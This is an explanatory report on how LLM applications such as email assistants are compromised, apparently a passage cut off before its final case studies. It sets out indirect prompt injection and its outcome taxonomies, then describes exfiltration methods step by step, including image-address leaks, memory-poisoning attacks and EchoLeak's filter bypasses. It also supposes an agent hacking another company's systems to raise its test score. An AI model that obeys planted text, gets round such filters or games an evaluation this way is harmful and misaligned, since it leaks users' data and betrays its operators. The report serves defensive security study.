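# Ways AI systems can be compromised: disclosure, execution and user belief

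## What it means to compromise an AI system

An attacker compromises an AI system by gaining influence over what it does, against the wishes of the people who run it or rely on it. This report covers applications built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. They include chatbots, search assistants, coding assistants and programs that handle a person's email. An attacker can sometimes compromise one just by writing a few sentences where the system will later read them, without breaking into the computer it runs on.

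An attacker may use that influence to learn something the system should keep private, or to make the system act, for example by sending a message or deleting a file. The attacker may also want to make the user believe something false. This last case differs from the others because the damage happens in a person's mind, and the computer may record nothing unusual.

### The parts of an application

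In a deployed application, ordinary software surrounds the model, assembling the text that goes in and acting on the text that comes out. The input, called the *context*, is all the text the model receives before it answers. Developers usually begin it with a *system prompt*, which gives standing instructions about the application's job and its limits. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a prompt telling the model that it is a helpful financial assistant and should be concise. The user's request and the conversation so far follow the system prompt.

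Many applications then add documents. If the user asks about a company's income, the software searches a database or the web for relevant reports and pastes them into the context. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Some applications also keep a memory by saving notes or whole conversations and pasting them into later conversations. A saved conversation can include the documents retrieved during it, so text from a web page may reappear in the context weeks after the user last looked at that page.

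*Tools* are functions that let the application take actions, such as sending email, as well as produce text. The model itself only writes a request in a fixed format, which names a function such as "send email" and fills in the recipient and the message. The surrounding software then runs that function with whatever permissions the user has granted. The result goes back into the context, and the model produces its next output. An *agent* is a system that repeats this loop until it has finished a task.

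Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, a security study of email agents in real use, put the arrangement compactly. At step *t* the agent's context is

C_t = ⟨P_sys, I_u, M_t, Ω⟩

where P_sys is the system prompt, I_u the user's instruction, M_t the mailbox content retrieved so far and Ω the set of available tools. The agent's next action depends on all four together. The developer writes the first and supplies the last, and the user writes the second. Anyone who knows the user's email address can write part of the third.

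The loop ends with an answer, which a person reads. Sometimes a machine uses it too. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an application may use the model's output to fill in part of a web page or to build a command that runs without human supervision. The person typically sees the finished answer and little of the material that went into it.

### Why data can work as instructions

Attackers have long been able to make older software run data as commands. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) gives two examples. In a buffer overflow, an attacker sends a string of data so long that part of it runs as code. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of database language into a web form field, such as the one for a name, and the database executes it.

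Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the database a command with a placeholder for the user's text and supplying that text separately. The database engine processes the two differently, so it never interprets the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no such separation on which to build a similar fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, and it receives the system prompt, the user's question and a stranger's email as one sequence.

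*Prompt injection* exploits this with text that a model treats as an instruction, although whoever wrote it had no right to instruct the model. In the direct form, the user types something meant to override the developer's rules. Schneier mentions someone who got a car dealership's chatbot to sell a car for one dollar. The risk there falls on the business that runs the chatbot.

In *indirect prompt injection*, a third party plants instructions in material the system will read. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and showed several ways to deliver the instructions. An attacker can leave them on a web page for a search to retrieve, send them by email, or trick users into copying them into a chatbot. When Greshake and colleagues tested the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's browser, instructions on a web page affected the model even though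 a human visitor could not see them. In an example from David C, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one applicant has hidden a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it. The attacker does not use the application directly, and the person harmed is often its main user, as Vassilev and colleagues observe.

Models have some information about where text comes from. Developers wrap each part of the context in tags that mark it as system prompt, user message or tool output, and they train models to give some parts more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how models represent these tags internally. They placed identical passages of web text inside different tags and trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to tell from the model's internal activity which tag surrounded a passage. Because only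 the tags differed, the probe could not rely on the content of the passages. When they then gave the model text phrased like a user's request but tagged as tool output, the probe classified it mostly as user text.

So the tags do register, but the style of the writing registers in the same place and outweighs them. Ye and colleagues also found that, across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. This is a correlation, but they also provide evidence that the confusion is a cause. When they reworded one kind of injected text to remove its characteristic style but keep its argument, it succeeded far less often. The result fits David C's view that training and labelling add a distinction to a technology that does not enforce one. Training and labelling may lower the odds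 of an attack, but they do not provide anything like the database programmer's guarantee.

### The confused deputy

Influence over a model matters more when the model's output carries authority. Security engineers use the term *confused deputy* for a program that has legitimate authority and that someone else tricks into misusing it. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

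Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute. Engineers gave the compiler permission to write files in its home directory so that it could save statistics on its own use. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could also have the compiler write debugging output to any file they named, and one customer named the billing file. The customer did not have permission to alter that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the output was written there and the billing information was lost.

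Every line of the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler ran with authority from both its owner and its customer but had no way to specify which it was using for a given file. Hardy proposed combining a file's name and the permission to write to it in a single token called a capability. A customer could then give the compiler only the access that the customer already had.

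An email assistant is in a similar position to the compiler. It has its owner's permission to search, send and delete email, and it reads messages from everyone who writes to its owner. David C adapts Hardy's term, calling language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Engineers could fix the compiler by making it declare whose authority it was using, but a model has no reliable record of whose words led to a given output. David C therefore recommends that developers accept some confusion as an ongoing risk and limit what the system can do when it occurs.

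The comparison fits some attacks better than others. An assistant that deletes a message because a stranger told it to is misusing a permission in Hardy's sense. When an attacker gets it to write a false summary, the assistant uses only its ordinary permission to answer a question. The attacker then exploits the reader's trust in the answer, which no operating system checks.

### One message, three outcomes

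An invented example shows how the outcomes differ. Maria, who does the accounts at a small firm, asks her email assistant every morning to summarise her ten most recent messages. The assistant can search her mailbox and can send and delete mail. An outsider who knows only her email address sends her a message containing planted instructions. Wu and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, who has no access to the victim's device or password, the mail server or the assistant's settings.

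The mail server delivers the message like any other. When Maria makes her usual request, the software fetches the ten messages, including the outsider's, and pastes them into the context below the system prompt and her instruction. The attack fails if the model treats the outsider's message as mail to summarise, but if the model treats it as instructions, the result depends on what the message asks for.

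Suppose they ask for a colleague's salary review. The model writes a request to search the mailbox, the software runs it, and the review enters the context. The model then writes a request to send the text to an outside address. This request is well formed and within the assistant's permissions, so the software sends the email. This is a *disclosure attack*, an attack that makes the AI system reveal information to someone not entitled to it. Email is one *outbound channel*, a route by which data can leave the system. Vassilev and colleagues mention another, in which the model's answer includes an image whose web address contains the private data. The data leaves when Maria's device tries to load the image.

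Suppose instead that the planted text contains an instruction for the assistant to delete a supplier's payment reminder, or to send a fraudulent link to everyone in Maria's address book. The model writes the request and the software carries it out, but nobody learns any secret. This is an *execution attack*, in which the AI system carries out an action its user or operator did not want.

In the remaining version, the model requests only the search Maria asked for. The planted text instructs it to report that the supplier has changed its bank account, or to leave out the supplier's fraud warning. Maria reads the summary and believes it. This is a *belief attack*, in which a user or operator comes to hold a false or slanted belief because of what the AI system says or leaves out.

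| | Disclosure | Execution | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attack damages | The secrecy of the salary review | The state of the mailbox, or what goes out in Maria's name | The accuracy of what Maria thinks |
| Who suffers first | The colleague, and Maria as keeper of the data | Maria, or the contacts who receive the link | Maria, then the firm if she pays the wrong account |
| What it leaves behind | A sent message, or a web request in a log | A missing or an extra message, and a record of the tool call | A mismatch between the summary and the original mail |

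Belief attacks, in the bottom row, are harder to count than the other two kinds. An administrator who suspects one of the first two can search the logs for a tool call or web request that Maria never asked for. A belief attack leaves only the hostile message in the inbox and a summary that differs from its sources. Maria would have to read the original messages to notice, and she uses the assistant to avoid doing that. Greshake and colleagues expect the danger to grow where checking is hard, as with long documents or ones in a foreign language. All three attacks can also run alongside the task the user requested. Maria may receive an accurate summary of nine messages while the assistant is also sending out the salary review. An attack has the property of *concealment* when it leaves no sign of itself in the answer the user sees.

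The categories overlap because the same mechanism can serve more than one of them. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a public contest in which contestants attacked a simulated email assistant, much like Maria's, using only emails. To win, an email had to get into the model's context, evade the defences and cause the model to call the send-email tool with the right details. At the first three levels of difficulty, the goal was to send a fixed, harmless word to a fixed address, which is execution alone. At the fourth, the message had to contain a profit forecast from someone else's email. The tool call was the same, but it now sent out a secret, so the outcome was a disclosure. The outcome determines the category, and a single attack can belong to two. If Maria pays money into the wrong account after reading a false summary, the attack on the assistant is still a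 belief attack, because Maria made the payment herself.

Belief attacks also differ in that they do not always need an injected instruction. An attacker can put a document containing falsehoods into the collection that an application searches, and the model may repeat them as it would anything else it retrieved. Vassilev and colleagues class this as poisoning the knowledge base. The attack still enters through material the system reads, but nothing in that material has to look like a command.

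### Attack, accident and unprompted misbehaviour

An assistant can also leak a secret without a hostile email. Suppose Maria asks it to send the salary review to David in personnel, and it picks a different David, a customer, from her address book. The secret is out, but nobody compromised the assistant, because nobody set out to obtain the review. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues likewise excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary.

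Coding assistants were involved in several accidents of this kind in the autumn of 2026. In November, *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that an assistant, unable to find a configuration file during a routine code review, read out all the computer's environment variables (settings that often include credentials), which exposed working passwords. The same month, InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) described how Anthropic's coding tool stored secrets in a local settings file when developers told it to stop asking for permission. Some of those files ended up in public code repositories, where the security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in them and 1,160 more in related files and histories. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reported a leak that affected more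 than 300 organisations and included billing records.

Such accidents show what these systems can reach, and so what an attacker could reach through them. They are not evidence of how often attackers try or succeed, and counting them as disclosure attacks would inflate the total. Accidents and attacks can be hard to tell apart because a log may show the same file going to the same wrong place in both cases. To identify an attack, an investigator has to find the planted text or some other trace of a person who wanted the result.

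Agents can also do harm by misbehaving, without an accident of this kind or an outsider's involvement. For example, an agent taking its developer's test of how well it finds security flaws might break into another company's computers to look for the answers and improve its score. The other company has suffered a real intrusion, but the intruder is the AI system, and no outsider directed it. The case is less clear if several agents take the test together and can leave each other notes. If one agent's note draws another into the break-in, the second is acting on text whose author had no right to instruct it, which comes close to the definition of prompt injection. Misbehaviour is still the better description because no person is behind the text, and the remedy lies more in how developers train and contain their agents than in blocking text from outsiders.

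## How published threat models sort the outcomes of an attack

Security engineers use a *threat model* to set out what they want to protect, who might attack it, what the attacker can reach and what counts as a successful attack. Published threat models for indirect prompt injection largely define the attacker in the same way, as an outsider who can put text where the system will read it, but they sort the outcomes differently. The sorting matters because an organisation that records deleted messages and false summaries in the same category cannot later tell how often each happened.

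### The security triad

Most schemes build on three properties that engineers protected long before language models existed. Confidentiality means that private information stays secret, integrity means that nobody improperly changes information, and availability means that information and services are ready when people need them. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) dates the first official mention of this triad to the early 2000s, although the ideas are decades older, and notes that some people want to extend it. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) applies the triad unchanged to language models. Its review narrowed 2,217 references to 198 that propose attacks or defences, and labelled threats by the property they damage.

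Some attacks are easy to classify under the triad. If Maria's email assistant sends a colleague's salary review to an outsider, confidentiality has failed. If it deletes a supplier's reminder, integrity has failed. A false summary is harder to classify because the messages themselves are unchanged. Integrity has failed only if the summary counts as information that the attacker improperly changed.

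Greshake and colleagues drew up the first list of harms from indirect prompt injection in 2023. They sorted the harms by threat instead of technique so that the list would still apply as techniques improved. Its six headings are information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and availability. Information gathering is largely disclosure, and intrusion is mostly execution. In one demonstration of intrusion, the model fetched new instructions from a mock attacker's server before answering the user. Malware includes answers that recommend a harmful link, which work only if a person trusts them. It also includes prompts that make an email assistant forward the same prompt to the user's contacts, and these can spread without anyone believing anything.

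Manipulated content is the category closest to user belief. Greshake and colleagues point out that these attacks corrupt the task the user asked for, such as a search or a summary, whereas in their other demonstrations the model performs a side task for the attacker. They call an arbitrarily wrong summary an "untargeted integrity attack" because the attacker does not choose the wrong answer in advance. An attacker can also bias answers in a chosen direction without specifying any particular falsehood. When the researchers planted a biography of a conservative or liberal user, with an instruction to agree with that user but no list of topics, Bing Chat's answers often leaned the same way across different political subjects.

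Rehberger applied the triad to exploits against commercial products, and some of the placements are awkward. The confidentiality group includes an attack in which a web page got an agent to download and run malware. That attack gives an outsider control of a computer, even if the outsider never reads anything on it. The integrity group is mostly output that could trick a reader, such as a scam message in a document summary.

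Vassilev and colleagues would put the malware case elsewhere. Their taxonomy gives attackers of generative AI four objectives:

- **Privacy compromise:** obtaining restricted information.
- **Integrity violation:** making the system depart from its intended purpose and produce output that suits the attacker.
- **Availability breakdown:** denying other people timely use of the system.
- **Misuse enablement:** getting around restrictions that the owner has placed on the system, for example to produce output that could harm someone.

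The integrity category covers false summaries, suppressed sources and recommendations of fraudulent products. It also covers agents that an attacker hijacks to perform a malicious task, so the malware case belongs there. Two analysts could therefore both follow the triad and still record the same incident under different properties. Vassilev and colleagues write that integrity violations let attackers "weaponize the trust" people place in these systems, a phrase that fits a false summary better than an agent that silently deletes files.

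Privacy compromise closely matches disclosure. Vassilev and colleagues extend privacy compromise to a model's training data and weights, but an attacker who extracts those through the system is still getting information they aren't entitled to.

Availability attacks and misuse fall outside the categories of disclosure, execution and user belief. An attacker who makes an assistant refuse every request has not learned anything, caused a new action or made the user believe something false. In a typical misuse case, the user gives the instructions and gets what they asked for, and the victim is someone else.

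Some availability attacks also lead to unwanted actions or false beliefs. An injected prompt can make the model carry out a long background task the user did not want before it answers. Greshake and colleagues describe a stealthier version that corrupts search queries or results, forcing the model to make things up. The attacker may only have meant to disrupt the service, but a user who accepts the invented answer now believes something false. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker seeks, which in a case like this differs from the result.

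### Lists of risks and maps of components

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of risks for developers. In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released a Top 10 for agentic applications, written with help from more than 100 experts. Its entries, as reported in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, include tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, compromised suppliers, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory and cascading failures. A compromised supplier is a way into a system, poisoned memory is a place where an attack can persist, and unexpected code execution is a result, so one attack could match all three.

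The ninth entry, human-agent trust exploitation, concerns people who trust an agent too much. SecureFlag, a security training company, says attackers can use this trust to influence decisions, extract sensitive information or push users into approving risky actions. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09*, a vendor's guide to the entry, gives invoice fraud through an AI assistant as one example. The entry is the agentic list's closest equivalent to user belief, but it also covers how the attacker uses that belief.

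OWASP keeps a separate list for language-model applications in general, which it updated in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the ten categories, which include sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency and misinformation. These three match disclosure, execution and belief more closely than anything in the other schemes, but the match is still loose. Excessive agency means that a system can do more than it should, whether or not an attacker takes advantage of it. Misinformation includes errors that a model makes without any attacker.

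*AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, sorts attacks by the part of the agent they target. Its six classes are perception, reasoning, memory and learning, action, the interaction of many agents, and the human overseer. These classes do not correspond to outcomes. Text hidden in a web page, for example, targets perception but can lead to a glowing product summary, a stolen password or a forced click on an advertisement. This kind of scheme helps an engineer decide which component to protect, but describing what happened to the victim requires a second label. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a user study, in effect uses both labels, since it attacks an agent's perception, memory and action to test whether the user is deceived.

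In a human-in-the-loop trap, the attacker uses the agent to target the person supervising it. Franklin and colleagues suggest that attackers might wear a reviewer down with requests until approval becomes automatic, or present a technical summary that a non-expert would probably authorise. They list 18 named mechanisms under the other five classes and none under this one, which they call "a largely unexplored attack surface". The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* quotes Franklin as writing on X that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. Both statements can be true, but the evidence for this class is thin. The paper cites an incident report in which hidden text made summarising tools repeat ransomware commands as repair instructions. This shows that an attacker can produce such output, but not how often people would follow it.

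Franklin and colleagues end by asking what "our most powerful tools will be made to believe". They mean the agent's beliefs, but a belief attack, as defined earlier, requires a person to form a false belief. If a forged invoice misleads an accounting agent and the agent pays it before anyone looks, no person has formed a false belief, so this is an execution attack.

| Scheme | Disclosure | Execution | Belief | No match |
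|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security triad | Confidentiality | Integrity | Integrity, if an answer counts as protected information | Availability |
| Greshake and colleagues | Information gathering | Intrusion; self-spreading malware | Manipulated content; fraud; harmful links | Availability |
| Rehberger | Confidentiality | Mostly confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Privacy | Integrity | Integrity | Availability; misuse |
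| OWASP, agentic list | Identity and privilege abuse, in part | Tool misuse; unexpected code execution | Human-agent trust exploitation | Supply chain; cascading failures |
| OWASP, language-model list | Sensitive information disclosure | Excessive agency | Misinformation, in part | Supply chain; unbounded consumption |
| Franklin and colleagues | Data exfiltration, a kind of action trap | Other action traps | Reasoning traps; poisoned knowledge bases; human-in-the-loop traps | Congestion and some other multi-agent traps |

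None of these schemes divides outcomes into exactly disclosure, execution and belief. The main obstacle is integrity, which most of them leave whole.

There is a reasonable case for keeping tool calls and text written to the user in one category. Both are model output, and an attacker who can dictate one can often dictate the other. A developer training a model to ignore planted instructions may not care which one the instructions ask for.

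Ordinary software handles a tool call before it takes effect, so a developer can have that software check the recipient, refuse the request or keep a record, but the model's text goes straight to the reader. If Maria's firm removes her assistant's ability to send mail, a planted message can't make it send any, but the assistant can still tell her that a supplier has changed its bank account. Attacks on tool use and attacks on user belief also need different tests, because a log of tool calls does not show what a person believes.

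### Semantic attacks and cognitive hacking

The idea behind belief attacks is older than chatbots. In *What Is Information Warfare?* (1995), the defence analyst Martin Libicki described *semantic attacks*, in which a system appears to work correctly but gives answers that differ from reality. Libicki's examples involved sensors, and in one of them the attacker deceives a machine. If a nuclear plant shuts down whenever its instruments register an earthquake, someone who fools the instruments can shut it down without touching its software.

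In an October 2000 essay, Schneier took up the term "semantic attack" and applied it to attacks on people. The essay divides network attacks into three waves: physical attacks on wires and computers, syntactic attacks that exploit flaws in how software operates, and semantic attacks that exploit how people assign meaning to content. Schneier's main example was a forged press release from that August, claiming that the chief executive of Emulex, a maker of network equipment, had resigned and that the company would restate its earnings. A news service distributed the release, and Emulex shares lost more than half their value before the company could correct the story.

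*Cognitive Hacking* (2002), by Cybenko, Giani and Thompson, defines a cognitive hack as an attack on an information system that depends on changing users' perceptions and, through them, users' behaviour. This is stricter than the definition of a belief attack, which doesn't require a change in behaviour. Investigators can observe behaviour, which is an advantage of the stricter definition, but it leaves out cases where a user has been misled and has not yet acted. If Maria believes a false summary but does nothing about it, only the belief attack has succeeded.

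Attacks through a language model differ from the older cases because the model rewrites what it reads. The Emulex forgery reached investors as a press release in the forger's own words, and a suspicious reader could have telephoned the company. With an assistant, a stranger's email can change what Maria is told about an honest supplier's email, and she reads the result in the same style as the nine accurate summaries around it. Greshake and colleagues describe the model as an intermediate layer between users and information, which people may trust more than they should.

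### Is a false belief a security failure?

Some dispute that misleading output belongs in a threat model. They can argue that it is a problem of content quality, since models make mistakes even without an attacker. Rehberger notes that vendors have settled on the same response to loss of integrity, a notice telling users that AI makes mistakes. On the content-quality view, a user who relies on an unchecked answer has ignored that warning, and it matters little whether an attacker or the model caused the error.

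A stronger version of the argument is that software can enforce rules about who may read a file or run a command, but not a rule that every answer be true. Software has no independent way to check what is true. A search assistant that accurately repeats a web page containing lies is working as intended. If that counted as a security failure, every successful piece of propaganda would also count as a computer intrusion.

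In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this side. They tried to match the ten risks in OWASP's 2025 list for language models to entries in MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. Sensitive information disclosure matched an entry on exposing information to the wrong people, and excessive agency matched entries on missing authorisation and authentication. Misinformation was the only risk they could not match. This is because, they say, misinformation comes from how models generate text, whereas the other weaknesses come from flaws in how programmers built the software.

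That result is less decisive than it looks, because Singh and colleagues did not use CWE-451, the catalogue's entry for user interfaces that misrepresent critical information. The entry covers cases such as a browser showing a false address, which helps a fraudulent site pass as a bank. Browser makers fix such flaws as security bugs, although the only immediate effect is that someone believes something untrue.

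The best argument for counting belief as a security matter rests on who was entitled to influence the answer, not on whether the answer is true. Maria asked for a summary of her mail, and the supplier was entitled to describe its own bank account, but an outsider was not entitled to decide what the assistant would report about the supplier. The outsider exceeded their authority just as someone who makes the assistant delete a message does, and this would be so even if the planted statement were accurate. A general warning about mistakes does little against this, because an attacker, unlike a random error, can choose the victim and the moment. Rehberger describes an instruction in an email that takes effect only when a particular person, such as the chief executive, has the assistant process it.

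This argument seems the better one for injected instructions. It also explains why poisoned documents are harder to classify. Someone who secretly adds a false record to a company's private knowledge base has changed information without permission, which is a breach of integrity in the traditional sense. Someone who publishes falsehoods on their own website hasn't broken any access rule, and an assistant that repeats them has mainly chosen its sources badly. Public collections that anyone may edit fall between the two, since the attacker has permission to write but not to deceive, and reasonable people can disagree about how to classify them. Vendors have to draw a line somewhere among these cases in their bug-bounty rules, which determine the flaws they will pay outsiders to report.

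The 2026 OWASP list reflects the disagreement. According to Cyber Security News, its compilers had 7,714 recorded incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, and weighted practitioners' votes at about 75% and the incident data at 25%. Misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh, but Invicti, a security vendor, reports that it ranked far higher in the incident data. Prompt injection ranked first, although relatively few recorded incidents involve it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Practitioners may be undervaluing false answers, but the high count for misinformation is not a count of belief attacks, because some of the incidents came from collections of AI harms that include ordinary errors.

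### Attacks that chain outcomes

Attackers often influence what a user believes as a step toward another outcome, such as disclosure. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this in Bing Chat. They planted an instruction to find out the user's real name by persuasion, without raising suspicion, and then one of them played the user and asked about the weather. The chatbot answered and asked about the user's plans and work. When the user said they were a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under their real name. Once it had the name, it offered a link to a supposedly exclusive website, and the link's address contained a code made from the name. Clicking the link would have sent the name to whoever ran the site.

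Vassilev and colleagues call this pattern a blend of integrity and privacy attacks. The outcome is disclosure, but the system did not hold the secret at the start. The user supplied it under a false impression of why the chatbot was asking. Restricting the assistant's access to files would not have prevented the disclosure, although blocking links to unfamiliar sites might have. Because a researcher played the user and gave the name deliberately, the demonstration shows that the model could carry on such a conversation but provides little evidence of how many people would cooperate.

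The chance that a chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step:

P(disclosure) = P(model follows) × P(user answers | model follows) × P(data gets out | user answers)

The vertical bar means "given that". As a made-up example, suppose the model follows the planted text 60% of the time, 20% of users then answer, and the data gets out in 90% of those cases. The attack succeeds about 11% of the time (0.6 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.108), whereas a test of the model alone would give 60%.

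In other chains, the attacker collects the data first and needs the user only at the end. One of Rehberger's exploits had Microsoft's Copilot gather information from a user's inbox and hide it in a link. The information left the system only when the user clicked the link, falsely believing it was harmless.

A user may also approve an action because of a false belief. Developers commonly respond to execution attacks by having the system ask for confirmation before it does anything important, which gives attackers a reason to mislead the user. Suppose Maria's assistant asks whether it may send the meeting notes to David, but the attachment is really the salary review. If she agrees, the software sends a file she didn't mean to share, so the attack combines belief with disclosure. Rehberger recommends clearly showing the user what a tool will do, and with what data, before it runs. If ordinary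 software displays the file name and address directly from the tool call, the model can't misdescribe them.

Now suppose the assistant accurately describes what it will do when it asks Maria to approve a payment of 4,000 euros to a certain account. She agrees because she believed a false statement in an earlier summary that the supplier had moved to that account. A more detailed confirmation screen would not help her, since everything on it is true. This is a belief attack, and the payment is its consequence. To catch it, she would have to check the supplier's account through a channel the assistant does not control.

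The logs are misleading in both versions. As SecureFlag points out, the person performs the final action that auditors see, so the logs show that the user approved it. An investigator who checks only the logs will attribute the loss to human error.

An attack can also begin with execution and affect belief much later. Rehberger found that planted text could make ChatGPT save false memories about a user without asking for confirmation. Saving the memory is an unwanted action, but it may do no harm until the model bases an answer on it in a later conversation. Someone who examines only that conversation will find the user's question, the saved memory and a wrong answer, but not the hostile web page or email that planted the memory.

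## Case reports: AI systems made to reveal private information

Most disclosure attacks need three conditions at once: hostile text reaches the model, the application can access private information, and there is a channel for sending information out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gave this combination its usual name. Maria's email assistant meets all three conditions because strangers can write to her, and the assistant can search her mailbox and send mail.

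A single tool can meet all the conditions for a leak. Willison's example is the official connector between AI agents and GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Anyone could file a public bug report for the agent to read. The agent could also read the user's private code and publish proposed changes that exposed it to the attacker. A user can also create these conditions by accident, by connecting one tool that reads private files and another that browses the web. Each vendor may have built its own tool sensibly, but neither controls how the user combines them.

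Removing any one condition stops the leak. Willison listed 17 products and features affected between April 2023 and June 2025, and wrote that vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the outbound channel. In case reports, "fixed" often means only that the vendor closed one such channel, which leaves the model as likely to follow planted instructions as it was before.

### What an attacker can obtain

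The system prompt is often the easiest thing to extract because, as Rehberger points out, it sits inside the same trust boundary as the user's message. The security company Lakera built a game, Gandalf, in which players try to talk a model into revealing a secret. The harm from a leaked system prompt depends on what the developer put in it. Leaking an instruction to be concise does little harm, but leaking a password does real harm, and Rehberger advises developers to keep sensitive data out of system prompts.

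Someone who extracts a system prompt this way doesn't need a planted document or a separate outbound channel, because the secret appears on their own screen. The same holds for training data. Language models memorise some of their training text, especially passages that occur many times, and a user with the right request can get a model to reproduce that text. It may include personal details that someone posted online years earlier.

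An attacker can also copy the model itself by collecting many of its answers and training another model to imitate them. In some cases, the details of the output are enough to work out part of the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Restricting an application's tools does little to prevent the extraction of training text or the model. The victims are also different: the people whose details were in the training text, or the company that paid to build the model.

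An application that serves many customers from one database may also expose one customer's records to another. This risk depends largely on the ordinary software that decides which records to fetch. If that software checks the user's permissions before passing any data to the model, a successful attack can expose only what that user could already open, though this can still be a great deal if the user is an employee with wide access.

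### Leaks through image addresses

From 2023 onwards, researchers found that one product after another could leak private data through the web address of an image. Chat applications commonly display answers written in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text that can include an image by giving its address. The user's browser loads the image as soon as the answer appears, and the image can be invisible.

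Rehberger reported this flaw in at least 11 products, including Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude, Google Bard and GitHub Copilot Chat. Data could leak in a similar way through messaging programs such as Slack, Discord and Teams, which automatically fetch a preview of any link in a message. Text planted on a web page made one ChatGPT plugin, Chat with Code, switch a user's private GitHub repositories to public, exposing the data without sending it anywhere. OpenAI removed the plugin.

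These were one researcher's tests of live products, and vendors repaired the products one at a time, which could be slow. Rehberger told OpenAI about the image channel in April 2023, according to *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on his blog *Embrace The Red*. That December, OpenAI added a check on whether an address was safe to display, but the check ran on the user's device and only in the web version of ChatGPT. The iPhone app remained vulnerable, and the Android and Mac apps later shipped with the same flaw.

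The remaining gap became more serious when OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory. In the attack that Rehberger named SpAIware, the user asks ChatGPT to look at an untrusted website or document. Text planted there makes ChatGPT save a memory that instructs it to send the user's messages and its own replies to the attacker through image addresses. The leak then continues in every new conversation.

Rehberger reported in May 2024 that web pages could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report, classifying the problem as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. In June, Rehberger sent a working demonstration of the continuous leak, and OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September. Rehberger's account describes a proof of concept and mentions no victims.

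The fix closed the image channel, but websites could still plant memories. The security company Radware later built on this weakness in a demonstration called *ZombieAgent*. Researchers gave ChatGPT a file that planted a memory, and from then on ChatGPT leaked sensitive data before answering each question.

EchoLeak, found in January 2025, used an image address to take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email, files and chats. Its finders were Aim Labs, the research department of the company Aim Security. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains the path:

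1. The attacker sends an employee an email whose instructions seem to address the human recipient. It never mentions an AI system, and Microsoft's filter for planted instructions lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something else, such as the company's rules on leave. The email is long and covers many common office topics, so Copilot's search retrieves part of it for many different questions.
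3. Copilot follows the instructions, picks out the most sensitive information in its context and writes it into an image address. Another Microsoft filter removes outside links, but misses a less common way of writing them.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image. Microsoft allows images only from approved sites, but one of those sites belongs to a Teams service that will fetch any address it receives. Teams passes the request, and the secret, to the attacker's server.

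The email also included an instruction not to mention the email in the answer, so the employee would have had little reason to suspect anything beyond a broken image. People call EchoLeak a *zero-click* attack because the employee did not have to open the email or follow a link, though they did have to ask Copilot a question that brought the email into its context. Anything else in the context could then leak, including the whole chat history and any files Copilot had retrieved.

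Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study, reports a weaker statement, that there was no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw. Both versions rely on Microsoft's word, and outsiders can't search its server logs to check. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June. It made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

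Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a real product, not that it had a known victim. Ravia calls it the first practical attack on a language-model application that adversaries could weaponise, while Willison (2025) describes it as an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. Willison seems more accurate about the mechanism, since data had been leaking through image addresses for two years. An exploit that Rehberger found in Copilot in 2024 also arrived by email, but it needed the user to click a link. EchoLeak needed no click and got past several safeguards that Microsoft had added in the meantime.

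### Requests that arrive by a trusted route

Blocking suspicious text from strangers is less useful when the attacker's request reaches the model by a route the software already trusts, as in three cases from 2026.

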